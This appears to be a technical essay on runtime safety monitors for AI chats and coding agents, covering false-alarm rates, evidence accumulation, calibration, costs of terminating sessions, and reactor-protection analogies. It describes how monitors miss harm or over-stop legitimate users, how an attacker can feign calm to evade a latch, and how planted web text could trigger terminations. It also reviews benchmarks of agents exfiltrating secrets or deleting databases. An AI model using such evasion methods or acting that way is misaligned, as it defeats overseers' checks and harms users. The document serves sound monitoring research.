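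False alarms add up across detectors running side by side just as they do across turns. RiskGate has two drift detectors and raises an alarm if either fires. If each has a false-alarm rate of $a$ and their errors are independent, the joint rate is $1-(1-a)^2$, almost double the rate of one. Marín and Chaudhary therefore set each detector to 0.5%, which keeps the joint rate within 1% whether or not the errors are independent. If the detectors tend to fire together, the joint rate is lower than the independent figure, because alarms that coincide leave more checks with no alarm. Marín and Chaudhary wrongly write that it can be higher in this case. Their correction also covers only a single check. RiskGate checks repeatedly as the agent works, so the chance of a false alarm during a run can exceed 1%, even though successive checks share most of their data and their alarms would cluster.

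### How often an alarm is right

A false alarm rate doesn't tell an operator what share of the alarms are false. That also depends on how common danger is. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested a detector that flagged 95.4% of the runs in which a coding agent did something harmful (its recall) and 5.6% of clean runs. If a share $b$ of all runs is bad, the share of alarms that are right is

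$$\frac{0.954\,b}{0.954\,b+0.056\,(1-b)}$$

At $b=8.1\%$, the share of bad runs in the larger test set, about 60% of alarms are right. Danger is presumably much rarer in most chat traffic. If $b$ were 0.1%, only about 1.7% of alarms would be right. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 would be dangerous, and the detector would catch 95 of them but also flag about 5,600 safe ones. A controller that terminated on every alarm would therefore end about 59 safe sessions for each dangerous one.

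These rates are per run, so they already include any accumulation over steps. They are also rough, because the 5.6% represents only about six false alarms in 108 clean runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put the share of correct alarms at a base rate of 0.1% between 3.6% and 0.8%. Most alarms would be false across that whole range. For even half the alarms to be right at that base rate, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of safe sessions. If each session has 40 independent turns, that is one false alarm in about 42,000 turns.

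An alarm that is right 1.7% of the time is still informative, since it raises the estimated probability of danger 17-fold. It may justify a more careful reply, but not ending the conversation.

### Calibrating on whole sessions

A designer can avoid the accumulation formula by measuring false alarms per session directly. If the controller acts as soon as any score crosses a threshold, only the highest score in the session matters. The designer collects safe sessions, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of these scores lies above it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor this way, and the monitor's alarm stays on once any step has crossed the threshold. Clustering within a session does not distort the threshold because each session counts once.

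The method needs a lot of safe sessions. Imagine a threshold so low that a share $\alpha$ of safe sessions would cross it. The chance that $m$ independent safe sessions all stay below it anyway is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that this hasn't happened, the designer needs $(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05$, or

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A limit of 5% requires 59 safe sessions, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. Rungs that should rarely fire in error, such as terminate, therefore need the most data.

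A detector calibrated on enough safe sessions can still be useless. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that had read planted instructions, a monitor scored bad runs above good ones about 92% of the time, but at the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 dangerous cases. The false-alarm rate in use can also exceed the calibrated rate. In the same tests, thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7% to 20%, apparently because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. Longer sessions would also raise the rate. If 1% of safe 40-turn sessions cross a threshold and turns are independent, about 2.5% of safe 100-turn sessions would cross it.

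With too little data, a monitor may never raise an alarm. Gao had only 23 independent safe examples for one benchmark, too few to certify even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the procedure set the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raised an alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does the same. This keeps false alarms low, but it makes a runtime controller fail-open.

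Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, limit a robot monitor's chance of missing a failure rather than its chance of raising a false alarm. The monitor watches for failures of a camera-based perception system, and its first alarm commits the robot to a fallback plan, such as landing a drone. Calibrating the monitor requires examples of failures, at least 20 for a 5% limit. With fewer, it always raises the alarm. This is fail-closed, but they point out that a monitor that always triggers isn't useful. A controller certified only for its false alarm rate may therefore default to failing open, the opposite of what the rule requires.

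### Evidence that can fall while the rung stays

A threshold on the highest score treats a session with one bad turn like a session with ten. A controller can use more of what it has seen by keeping a running total of evidence. After $t$ turns, with observations $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the total is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{dangerous})}{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\ \text{safe})}$$

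The running likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each turn multiplies it by how many times as likely that turn's observation is in a dangerous session as in a safe one.

If a detector raises an alarm on 1% of turns in safe sessions and 20% in dangerous ones, independently from turn to turn, each alarm multiplies the evidence of danger by $0.20/0.01=20$, and each quiet turn multiplies it by $0.80/0.99$, or about 0.81. Two alarms at the start of a session bring the evidence to 400, while one alarm followed by ten quiet turns leaves it at about 2.4.

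In a safe session the average multiplier is $0.01\times 20+0.99\times 0.81$, which is 1 apart from rounding. So the evidence moves around, but on average it doesn't grow. Statisticians call a non-negative running total an e-process if, when the session is safe, its average is at most 1 whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop and look. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then limits how often it can ever get high:

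$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\mid \text{safe}) \le \alpha$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this with the example of a gambler who makes only fair bets and so has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money. To see why, suppose a gambler starts with \$1 and stops on reaching \$20. If the gambler reached \$20 more than 5% of the time, the average outcome would be above \$1, and the bets wouldn't be fair.

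A designer can use this bound to set the threshold for each rung. If caution starts at evidence of 5, stabilise at 20 and terminate at 100, the probability that a safe session ever reaches those rungs is at most 20%, 5% and 1% respectively. These limits hold for a session of any length, whereas with a fixed false-alarm rate per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches certainty as the session gets longer.

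The inequality suits the one-way rule because both depend on whether the evidence *ever* reaches a given level. The evidence can fall even though the controller cannot return to a lower rung. After one alarm on the first turn, the session stays at stabilise while ten quiet turns bring the evidence down to 2.4. The fall still matters because a second alarm would then raise the evidence only to about 47, leaving the session at stabilise, whereas a second alarm immediately after the first would have ended the session.

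The order of alarms and quiet turns affects the rung but not the evidence. Ten quiet turns followed by one alarm also give 2.4, but that session never leaves normal. The controller can therefore treat two users differently for the rest of their sessions even when it has equal evidence about them.

The limits can also be loose. In this example, the evidence in a safe session reaches 20 only about 2% of the time, below the 5% limit, partly because it often jumps well past the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that a product with a fixed maximum session length could use a lower threshold and keep the same limit on false alarms, provided it doesn't monitor beyond that length.

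Waiting for evidence delays escalation. A dangerous session in the example has its first alarm after 5 turns on average, but needs about 7 or more turns for the evidence to reach 20 and about 11 or more to reach 100. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that no other e-process grows faster on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, if the probabilities are right.

A patient attacker can lengthen the wait by starting with harmless turns. Twenty of them bring the evidence down to 0.014, and two alarms in a row then raise it only to 5.6. Stopping the evidence from falling below 1 would prevent anyone from building up credit this way, but every alarm would then take it to at least 20, and 33% of safe 40-turn sessions would reach stabilise, the same figure as at the start of this section. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to that version because the average multiplier is no longer 1.

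The guarantee also depends on accurate probabilities. If safe sessions set off the detector on 2% of turns instead of 1%, the average multiplier becomes 1.19 and the guarantee no longer holds. It can also fail when false alarms cluster among certain users. The nurse from the earlier example sets off the detector as often as a dangerous user does, so more than nine in ten of her 40-turn sessions reach 100. If 5% of safe users were like her, over 4.5% of safe sessions would end, compared with the promised 1%. The designer could in principle fix this by including users like her when estimating the probabilities for safe sessions.

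In practice a designer doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from past sessions. Sadhuka and colleagues do this by training a simple classifier for each step. They then calibrate the alarm threshold on the highest evidence reached in whole successful runs, rather than using Ville's threshold. A comparison method that used a version of Ville's threshold exceeded its false alarm limit on two of three datasets. Schirmer and colleagues likewise found that a version of E-valuator designed to be valid at any time exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on one of the models they tested.

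### What each mistake costs

The right time for a controller to act depends on the loss from each mistake, so limits on false alarms don't determine it. The losses below are invented to show how the choice works. Gao gives a similar objective but did not measure the losses from false blocks or human review.

Let $p$ be the probability that the session is dangerous. Continuing normally costs 100 if it is and nothing if it isn't. Stabilising costs 30 if the session is dangerous, because some harm still gets through, and 1 if it is safe. Ending costs 5 if the session is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. The expected costs are

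$$C_{\text{continue}}=100p,\qquad C_{\text{stabilise}}=(1-p)+30p,\qquad C_{\text{end}}=5(1-p)$$

Stabilising becomes cheaper than continuing at $p=1/71$, or about 1.4%. Ending becomes cheaper than stabilising at $p=4/34$, or about 11.8%.

Assigning no loss to ending a dangerous session makes sense when the user is an attacker, who can do no more harm in that session once it is over. For a user in crisis, ending the conversation may itself do harm. The last column of the table uses an assumed loss of 40 for ending the conversation when the danger is real, so $C_{\text{end}}=5(1-p)+40p$.

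| Probability of danger | Continue | Stabilise | End, attacker | End, user in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 60.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 | 26.0 |

For the user in crisis, ending the conversation is never the best choice. Its expected loss exceeds that of stabilising by $4+6p$, where $p$ is the probability that the alarm is true, so the gap widens as the detector becomes more confident. The same is true of the choice, though not the size of the gap, for any losses that make ending worse than stabilising both when the alarm is true and when it is false. Ending can still be better than continuing, as it is here when $p$ is above 7.7%. A controller with no stabilise rung could therefore be right to end a conversation that a controller with one would keep going.

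A detector often can't tell an attacker from a user in crisis. If dangerous sessions were split evenly between the two, ending a session would be best only when the probability that it was dangerous was above about 29%. If three quarters or more of dangerous sessions involved people in crisis, ending the session would never be best.

The same alarm from the StepShield detector leads to different actions at the two base rates given earlier. If 8.1% of sessions are dangerous, an alarm raises the probability of danger to 60%, and ending the session has the lowest expected loss unless the person may be in crisis. If 0.1% are dangerous, an alarm raises it to 1.7%, which is barely enough to justify stabilising. With the same assumed losses, the evidence thresholds are also lower at the higher base rate. At 0.1%, the controller should stabilise at evidence of about 14 and end an attacker's session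 at about 133, fairly close to the 20 and 100 used above. At 8.1%, it should stabilise before any evidence arrives and end an attacker's session at 1.5.

The rewards used to learn RiskGate's thresholds don't match its designers' stated intention. They are +1.5 for a correct block, +0.5 for correctly allowing an action, −1.0 for a missed anomaly and −2.0 for a needless block. Marín and Chaudhary write that this asymmetry expresses a preference for overestimating risk and accepting some false positives, but it does the reverse, because a needless block is penalised twice as heavily as a miss. If $p$ is now the probability that an action is anomalous, the average reward is $1.5p-2(1-p)$ for blocking and $-p+0.5(1-p)$ for allowing, so blocking has the higher average reward only when $p$ is above 50%. With the two penalties swapped, the threshold would be 30%. Penalising needless blocks more heavily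 may be sensible in a business where most actions are harmless.

Expected losses also bear on whether a controller should ever step back down. Suppose the base rate of danger is 0.1% and there is an alarm on the first turn. The evidence is 20, the probability of danger is about 2%, and stabilising has the lowest expected loss. After ten quiet turns, the evidence is 2.4 and the probability is about 0.24%. Continuing normally would now have the lowest expected loss, at 0.24 compared with 1.07 for staying at stabilise, but the one-way rule forbids it.

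That calculation assumes that dangerous users keep setting off the detector on 20% of their turns. But a user who notices the change in the replies can write ten harmless messages. If every dangerous user did so, quiet turns would be almost uninformative, and the evidence would stay at about 22. The one-way rule in effect treats all quiet turns after an alarm as uninformative. With the costs above, staying at stabilise is right if more than about 60% of the dangerous users who set off that first alarm would then feign calm. This threshold depends heavily on the base rate. If 0.5% of sessions were dangerous, about 2% would be enough.

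## Reactor trips, circuit breakers and other stopping rules outside AI

Nuclear engineers had a one-way stopping rule decades before companies deployed large language models. IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets criteria for the systems that shut a reactor down or cool it in an emergency. US regulations require newer plants to meet it. Under the standard, a protective action that has begun must run to completion. Design reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who follow its *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) check the circuit diagrams for "seal-in" features, which keep the action going even if the signal that started it disappears. Draft NRC guidance (2015) describes the same check for a 1971 standard, so the rule is older than IEEE 603.

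A latch makes sense here partly because a trip changes the readings that caused it. When a reactor trips, neutron-absorbing rods enter the core and the power drops within seconds. A normal power reading after that shows that the trip worked, but the original fault may still be there. A controller that withdrew the rods at the first normal reading could send the reactor back into the same fault. A chat at the stabilise rung has a similar problem, because a user who receives only fixed replies may write calmer messages whether or not the danger has passed.

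The standard also requires deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, describes a dispute over this requirement when engineers voted on the 1980 edition. Some asked whether it prevented equipment from switching itself off when its work was done. The committee changed the text so that equipment may end a protective action automatically, but doing so doesn't return the system to normal. For instance, a pump could stop by itself when a tank was full while the emergency signal stayed latched. Similarly, a chat controller could stop repeating an emergency number once the user had acknowledged it and still keep the session at stabilise.

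Several details of the NRC guidance would transfer easily to software. The latch may include a time delay, and it may wait until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, provided the system still responds in time. This way, a momentary glitch doesn't have to shut down the plant. Restoring power after a failure should not release the equipment from its safe state. A chat service that kept each session's rung only in temporary memory would break that rule, because every conversation would return to normal whenever the server restarted.

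Operators can sometimes switch off a protection that a phase of operation doesn't need. When that phase ends, the system must restore the protection automatically. As with the one-way rule, automation can add protection without human approval.

### Voting among channels

Recovering from a false trip is expensive, so designers try to make false trips rare. They start by setting the trip threshold, or setpoint, far enough above normal operating levels to make a false trip unlikely, but far enough below the safety limit for the system to act in time.

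They can also measure the same quantity through several separate channels and require agreement. Suppose each of four channels falsely calls for a trip with probability $p$ and misses a real need for one with probability $q$, with independent errors. If the reactor trips when at least two channels call for it, then for small $p$ and $q$

$$P(\text{false trip}) \approx 6p^2, \qquad P(\text{missed trip}) \approx 4q^3$$

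because a false trip takes two false calls, which can come from any of six pairs of channels, and a missed trip takes three channels that fail. The table gives the exact results when both probabilities are 1%.

| Arrangement | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Two of four | 0.059% | 0.0004% |
| Two of four, one broken channel set to "trip" | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
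| Two of four, one channel bypassed | 0.030% | 0.030% |

The last two rows compare two ways to handle a broken channel. Under the NRC guidance, computer-based systems fail closed by putting the channel into a safe state, for example by setting it to "trip", unless an operator has already bypassed it. With these numbers, setting the channel to "trip" makes a false trip about 50 times as likely, because one more false call is then enough to cause it. Bypassing the channel halves the chance of a false trip but makes a missed trip about 75 times as likely.

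Either way, one broken channel doesn't shut the reactor down. In the invented conversation about the father's tablets, a single timeout ended the session. If the controller had used four detectors and counted a timeout as one vote, it would have needed a vote from a second detector to end the session.

The benefit depends on the channels' independence. If a tenth of each channel's errors had a cause that affected all four at once, two-of-four voting would give false trips about 0.15% of the time and missed trips about 0.1% of the time, the latter some 250 times the rate with independent channels. The NRC guidance therefore calls for separate wiring and power, and rules out shared sensing lines and reset switches. It also notes that a programming error can defeat redundant hardware. Four copies of one language model reading the same message would share nearly everything, so the nurse who asks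 about overdoses for her work would probably set off all four.

### What false stops cost

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output. At an assumed price of \$40 per megawatt-hour, that is \$960,000 in lost revenue, not counting repairs or inspections.

A false protective action can itself be dangerous. In one safety issue, the NRC considered how instruments that lose and then regain power can falsely activate emergency equipment. This could open valves that separate the reactor's high-pressure coolant from connected systems and raise the risk of losing coolant through them. Possible remedies included more reliable power supplies, better operator training and changes to the circuits.

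The US grid standard *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* requires equipment owners to find and fix the causes of faulty protective actions. A chat company could do the same for false terminations, but they would be harder to recognise. An engineer can inspect a power line after a trip to see whether there was a fault, but often nobody can tell what a user would have done if the chat had continued.

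Another way to avoid stops is to correct the fault before the plant reaches its trip point. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this on a simulated chemical plant with 11 automatic safety functions. Language-model agents could adjust the plant, for example by starting a standby pump, but could not override the safety functions. With no agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, and the loss came to \$399,000 under the paper's economic assumptions. With three of the four models tested, agents whose proposed actions were checked reduced the stops to between 5 and 8 and recovered \$209,000 to \$265,000.

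The type of check made a large difference for the fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops with no check, 7 when fixed rules screened its actions, and 15 when a language model judged them. In four scenarios in which the plant lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions evaluated would have kept the plant running. The plant is hypothetical, so the money figures mean little outside the simulation. But the arrangement resembles a good escalation ladder, because the agent can try to steady the process and the stop works whether or not the agent succeeds.

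### Refusing by default

Computer security has a related principle called fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965. A system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. The main argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to put an employee on a list of permitted users, the employee complains and the administrator corrects the list. An intruder missing from a list of banned users gets in, possibly without anyone noticing.

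This argument is weaker for a chat. If the controller ends a user's session by mistake, she may simply leave, and her session will look the same in the company's records as one the controller was right to end.

Applying the principle also requires a list of what is permitted. Such a list is feasible for an agent's tool calls, as in Progent, but nobody can list all the acceptable things a person might say. A chat detector therefore has to look for signs of danger, and it lets through whatever it doesn't recognise.

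Security engineers also count denial of use, where an attacker keeps legitimate users out, as a violation even if no data leaks. So a refusal isn't automatically the secure outcome, and a controller that an outsider can trick into ending someone else's session has a security flaw. An outsider might be able to end an agent's session just by planting alarming text on a web page that the agent will read.

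### Designs that hand control back

A household circuit breaker cuts the current when too much flows and stays off until someone switches it back on. Software engineers borrowed the name for a mechanism that sits between a program and a service it calls, such as a payment system, and that resets itself. The names of its three states follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed circuit, so "closed" here means almost the opposite of its meaning in "fail-closed".

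In the closed state, requests go through and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a limit, say 5 in a minute, the breaker opens. Requests then fail immediately without reaching the service, which gives it time to recover. After a set wait, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one or a few trial requests through. If they succeed, the breaker closes and clears its count. If they fail, it opens again and the wait starts over.

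A circuit breaker's trial request works because a broken service can't deliberately hide its fault, and because a failed trial results in only a failed request. In a chat, an attacker can behave harmlessly during the trial, and a failed trial can do more harm than a failed request.

Some breakers on overhead power lines reconnect automatically a few times after a trip, because many faults on these lines clear by themselves, as when the wind pushes a branch against a wire. If the fault is still there, the breaker locks open until a crew resets it. A chat controller could likewise step down once per session and latch at the next alarm. This would break the strict one-way rule but limit an attacker to one extra chance.

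The Simplex architecture, developed for control systems whose main software engineers can't fully verify, sets a more exact condition for return. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that has been verified, and logic that chooses between them. Let $V(x)$ measure how far the system's state $x$ is from a safe operating point, scaled so that the simple controller can keep the system within the region $V(x)\le 1$ if it starts there. The logic lets the complex controller act only if every possible next state also has $V\le 1$. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. The logic may return control to the complex controller once the state is well inside the region, for instance when $V(x)\le 0.5$. The gap between 0.5 and 1 prevents rapid switching. A designer can add other conditions for return, such as restarting the complex controller.

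In this design, safety doesn't depend on how often control switches between the two controllers. At each step, either the logic has checked that the complex controller's action keeps the state inside the region, or the simple controller keeps it there. A one-way rule would reduce performance without strengthening that guarantee. But the proof assumes an accurate reading of $x$ and a known limit on disturbances such as wind. A latch is easier to justify when the reading can be wrong or someone can manipulate it.

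### When no stop is safe

Failing closed can mean different things even within one nuclear plant. According to the NRC guidance, the functions that trip the reactor should typically fail in the tripped state, while many of the functions that operate emergency equipment should leave the equipment as it is when they fail. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so a failure that switched off a running cooling pump could cause the accident the pump is meant to prevent.

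The emergency equipment has its own protective devices, which would normally stop a machine before it damaged itself. According to the NRC, plants block some of the less essential automatic stops and sound an alarm in the control room instead. This is acceptable only if an operator has enough time to respond. The machine may be damaged, but keeping it running can be more important during an accident.

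Whether a door is "fail-safe" depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. An electronic lock that keeps thieves out of a building should stay locked when the power fails, but a lock on an escape route must release so that people can get out. A fire door must swing shut to hold back smoke but still open when someone pushes it.

An aircraft in flight has no stop at all. Sinha and colleagues don't assume that a robot has a fallback that works everywhere, and they point out that a drone which loses its camera-based vision and lands blindly may come down in trees or on a road. They look instead for a recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without its vision. In their definition,

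$$f(x,\pi_R(g(x)),w)\in\mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for all } x\in\mathcal{X}_R \text{ and all } w\in\mathcal{W}$$

$g(x)$ is what the robot can still measure, $\pi_R$ is the recovery policy that maps that measurement to an action, $w$ is a disturbance from the range $\mathcal{W}$ that the designers allow for, and $f$ gives the next state. A drone at rest on the ground with its motors off meets the condition, but one hovering over a road doesn't.

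The drone must also be able to reach the recovery set when the alarm comes. Sinha and colleagues' controller therefore changes the normal flight only as much as needed to ensure there is always a fallback route that reaches the set within a fixed number of steps. Airlines similarly keep twin-engine aircraft within a set flying time of a suitable airport. Both accept a less direct route to keep a safe option available. In a chat, this might mean finding out early which emergency services cover the user's location, so that the controller has something useful to offer if it later has to stabilise or end the session.

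### What carries over to a conversation

A reactor's protective system acts on measured quantities. The 1971 standard defines a protective function in terms of sensed variables and, as quoted by the NRC, "values of the variables established in the design bases". In its guidance, the NRC prefers direct measurements, so protection against a loss of coolant flow would normally use flow sensors. A designer who uses pump speed instead must verify that it represents the flow in every event the system has to handle.

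A chat controller has no equivalent of a reactor's flow sensor and must rely on a detector's uncertain estimate from the text. No one knows the limit at which harm begins either, so a designer can't set a threshold a measured distance below it.

A conversation also has no known shutdown state. In its review of a small-reactor design by NuScale, the NRC counts a safety function as complete when all the equipment is in position and plant conditions are stable. If the operators have to evacuate the control room, they trip the reactors and start removing leftover heat before they leave, then monitor the plant from elsewhere. They know how a reactor should behave in that state and can check that it does. When a chat ends, the controller loses its only source of information about the user. She may call an ambulance or do nothing, and nobody has shown that the end of a conversation belongs to a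 recovery set.

The procedures carry over to language models better than the physics does. IEEE 603 requires designers to specify in advance when a protective action must start, what counts as completing it, when it needs automatic control, and which conditions allow a return to normal. A chat company could specify the same four things for each rung. It could also wait for a second, independent detector to agree before latching, save the current rung across server restarts, and keep the restriction in place after a fixed reply ends.

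The reset is harder to copy. A reactor operator decides whether to reset by using instruments that show the state of the plant and following written procedures. A chat user can reset the latch by opening a new session, without any check. A comparable reset would need a trained person to read the conversation and decide whether it could continue. The company would have to pay for that review and justify intruding on the user's privacy, and a user in an emergency would have to wait for it.

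## Experiments on detecting trouble in time

A controller with a latch acts on the first alarm in a session, so that alarm has to be correct and come before the harm. Researchers have recently measured the accuracy and timing of several kinds of detector, mostly on coding agents, mathematics problems and simulated tasks.

### The first alarm in a coding agent's run

StepShield tests detectors on runs in which a coding agent does something harmful, such as sending secrets to an outside server or deleting a database. Felicia and colleagues collected 127 incident patterns and had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but in one the agent turns to something harmful at a known step. The detectors received one proposed action at a time, before the agent carried it out. The main test used 108 harmful and 108 clean runs, built from patterns not used to develop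 the detectors.

| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Timely share of flagged harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| 23 behaviour rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Text patterns, then the judge if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

An alarm counts as timely if it comes at the harmful step or up to three steps later. The 89% excludes runs that the judge missed. Across all harmful runs, the judge gave a timely alarm in about 85%, and the text patterns in about 20%.

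On average, the text patterns fired five steps before anything harmful happened, because they matched code that also appears in ordinary work. Felicia and colleagues give such alarms no credit. A latch that terminates the run would still have prevented the harm in those cases, but it would also have ended 78% of the clean runs. A controller that only denies the flagged action would have blocked something harmless and let the agent continue. The study recorded only the first alarm in each run, so it isn't known whether the patterns would have fired again at the harmful step.

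A run that the text patterns flag is only slightly more likely to be harmful than a run picked at random. If 8.1% of all runs are harmful, as in StepShield's larger test set, 8.9% of flagged runs are harmful.

Even the judge's 5.6% false-alarm rate depends on StepShield's runs being short, at 12.7 steps on average. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at every step, it would flag about 36% of clean 100-step runs. The three-step window is also generous for some kinds of harm, since an alarm one step after the agent deletes a database comes too late, though the judge's median delay was zero.

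The best judge for a latch may differ from the best judge overall. Felicia and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1-mini for its recall and low cost, but o4-mini flagged 88% of harmful runs and only 0.9% of clean ones. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a controller that terminated on every alarm would end about 10 clean runs for each harmful run it ended with o4-mini, and 59 with GPT-4.1-mini. However, the 0.9% corresponds to about one false alarm in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

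The combined detector did much worse than the judge alone because any high-confidence result from the text patterns was final. In Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, the second stage reviews whatever the first flags. A low-compute detector can safely decide which actions need a closer look, but if it can set the latch by itself, the controller will also escalate on its false alarms.

StepShield tested only one set of text patterns, which is too little to support its conclusion that all monitors of this kind are unsuitable for real-time use. The harmful runs were also written for the study. An agent trying to avoid detection might make its harmful step less obvious, and the judge was already least timely on subtle permission changes, at 72%.

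### Stopping at the first bad score

E-valuator and CRC Monitor both determine when to stop using scores from a separate model, the verifier, which scores the output after each step. E-valuator combines the scores into the running evidence described earlier, while CRC Monitor stops as soon as any score crosses a threshold.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on runs that ended in a right or wrong answer, so their results concern mistakes, not harm. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed each of the four methods in the table to raise false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs.

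| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Threshold from Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score, uncorrected | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, threshold set on whole runs | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught the most failing runs among the methods that kept to the limit, but few companies would accept a controller that ended 31% of successful runs.

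Sadhuka and colleagues also measured how early stopping affects accuracy and token use. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57% when every run could finish. When e-valuator ended the runs it flagged, the model solved 49% and used 16% fewer tokens. About one in seven runs that would have reached the right answer ended early. This might be a reasonable tradeoff for mathematics, where a user could retry a failed problem, but it would be a poor one for conversations with people in crisis.

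CRC Monitor comes from Schirmer and colleagues. CRC stands for conformal risk control, a way of choosing the threshold from examples. The designer takes $n$ safe sequences and counts the number $k$ that a candidate threshold would flag. The monitor uses the threshold that flags most readily while satisfying

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted false alarm rate per sequence. With 99 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them.

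CRC can set a 5% limit on false alarms with 19 safe sessions, while the method described earlier needed 59. However, CRC's limit holds only on average over the sets of sessions that a designer might have collected. If there are no false alarms in the 19 sessions, the chance that the true rate is still above 5% is about $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that lets the designer choose how small this chance should be, but it caught fewer failures.

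Most of the study's results appear as graphs, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary, gives numbers. The MATH and FineHarm rows use a false alarm limit of 20%. The summary doesn't give the limit for the last row.

| Test | Caught, CRC | Caught, e-valuator | Point of alarm, CRC | Point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
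| FineHarm, harmful replies | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The point of alarm is the average share of the output or conversation that had passed when the monitor correctly stopped it. In the red-team conversations, people tried over several turns to get a model to produce harmful material.

The averages in the last row cover only the conversations that each monitor caught, so CRC Monitor's much lower average doesn't establish that it is faster. If e-valuator had caught everything CRC Monitor caught, at the same moments, and had found its additional 22% almost at the end, its average would still have been 55%. The MATH comparisons are fairer because the two monitors caught nearly the same share.

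An alarm would also be weak evidence of harm here. If CRC Monitor flagged 20% of the safe conversations and 32% of the harmful ones, an alarm would multiply the odds of harm by only 1.6. But most of the safe conversations were failed attacks, so the monitor might flag ordinary chats less often.

The large difference between the two tests of harm probably comes from the verifiers. For FineHarm, Schirmer and colleagues used a small model trained to spot harmful text in that collection. For the red-team conversations, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier without such training. Gao points out that PrefixGuard, a study of four agent benchmarks, had already found that a monitor can rank runs well and still give no usable first alarms at low false alarm rates.

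The papers disagree about how well simple thresholds work. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a calibrated threshold on the verifier's scores caught far fewer failures than e-valuator, whereas Schirmer and colleagues found the two roughly equal on MATH. They used different verifiers, and a more elaborate method can add less when the verifier is better. The signal also mattered more than the method when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external verifier with the model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

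### Monitors that fade with the clock

A monitor may keep a running total that fades over time, so that old trouble counts for less. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that this can fail badly when the fading is timed in seconds but the evidence arrives in steps.

The monitor tracks a number called frustration, which rests at 0.1. Eight fixed rules decide whether an agent's action raises it, and the alarm is on whenever it is at 0.7 or above. Half of any excess over 0.1 fades every 150 seconds, a rate chosen to resemble human emotion. At the alarm level, a pause of $\Delta t$ seconds therefore removes

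$$(1-2^{-\Delta t/150})\times(0.7-0.1)$$

Frustration fades by about 0.004 during a pause of 1.5 seconds and by about 0.145 during a pause of 60 seconds. The agents' actions raised it by between 0.015 and 0.036 on average. Frustration therefore rises faster than it fades and stays high when the agent works quickly, but almost all of it fades before the next action when the agent works slowly.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs with different pauses between actions. The actions themselves never changed.

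| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the alarm level | Actions with the alarm on, median run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

Only the middle column matters for a one-way controller. At 15 seconds, the alarm was on for four actions in the median run, so a reversible controller would have restricted the agent only briefly. A controller that terminated on the first alarm would have ended 14 of the 20 runs.

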